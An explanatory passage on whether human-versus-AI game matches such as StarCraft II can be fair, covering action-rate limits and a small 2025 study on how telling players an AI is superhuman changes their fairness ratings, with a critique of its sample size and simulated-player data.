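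Canaan and colleagues also doubt that a match between a person and a machine can be completely fair. They list seven ways the two sides can differ: what they perceive, how they can act, how much they have practised, what knowledge others have given them, their computing power, their emotions and their common sense. Action rate and reaction time are only part of one of these. They argue that a system matching a person in all seven would essentially have to be a flesh-and-blood human. DeepMind conceded only that no notion of fairness is universally accepted.

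An action limit can be worthwhile even if complete fairness is impossible. Another of Korzekwa's readers thought fairness was the wrong goal and that a limit should instead remove a confounding factor. If an agent wins at a speed that people can match, speed is no longer a likely explanation for the win, even though the agent has practised far more and never gets tired. Canaan and colleagues don't dismiss such contests either. They observe that after a program first reaches a milestone, researchers often build versions that rely less on very fast reactions.

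### What players consider unfair

A designer who wants a match to feel fair to the human player also has to find out what players object to. Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure*, had 32 people, from beginners to experts, play StarCraft II against an AI whose action rate varied. Some learned beforehand that the AI had superhuman abilities. After playing, participants rated the AI's fairness from 1 to 5.

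Participants often gave "inhuman speed" as a reason to suspect unfairness, according to a preliminary analysis. Chua and colleagues say the agent's action rate was capped in this part of the study, so a cap doesn't necessarily prevent the complaint. A person under attack can't count the agent's commands and may mistake good timing or precise control for speed.

What players had heard about the AI also seems to have affected their ratings. Beginners gave the superhuman AI an average of 3.50 when they hadn't been told about its abilities and 2.20 when they had. The ratings were 4.25 and 2.67 among intermediate players, and 3.75 and 3.00 among experts. Experts gave their lowest rating, 2.33, in the condition with a supposedly human-level opponent. If these differences are real, players' sense of fairness depends on more than the opponent's speed, and announcing that an agent is superhuman may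 reduce goodwill toward it more than a few extra actions per second would.

The evidence is thin, though, because the 32 participants were divided by three conditions and three levels of experience into nine groups, averaging fewer than four people each. Most of the study's other ratings come from players simulated by Google's language model Gemini, and these moved in the opposite direction. The simulated beginners rated the AI's fairness at 1.85 without the announcement and 3.65 with it. Elsewhere in the paper, Chua and colleagues report that the announcement lowered fairness ratings by about 0.7, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. A better test would have many more people play the same agent under several limits, without telling them which one applied.
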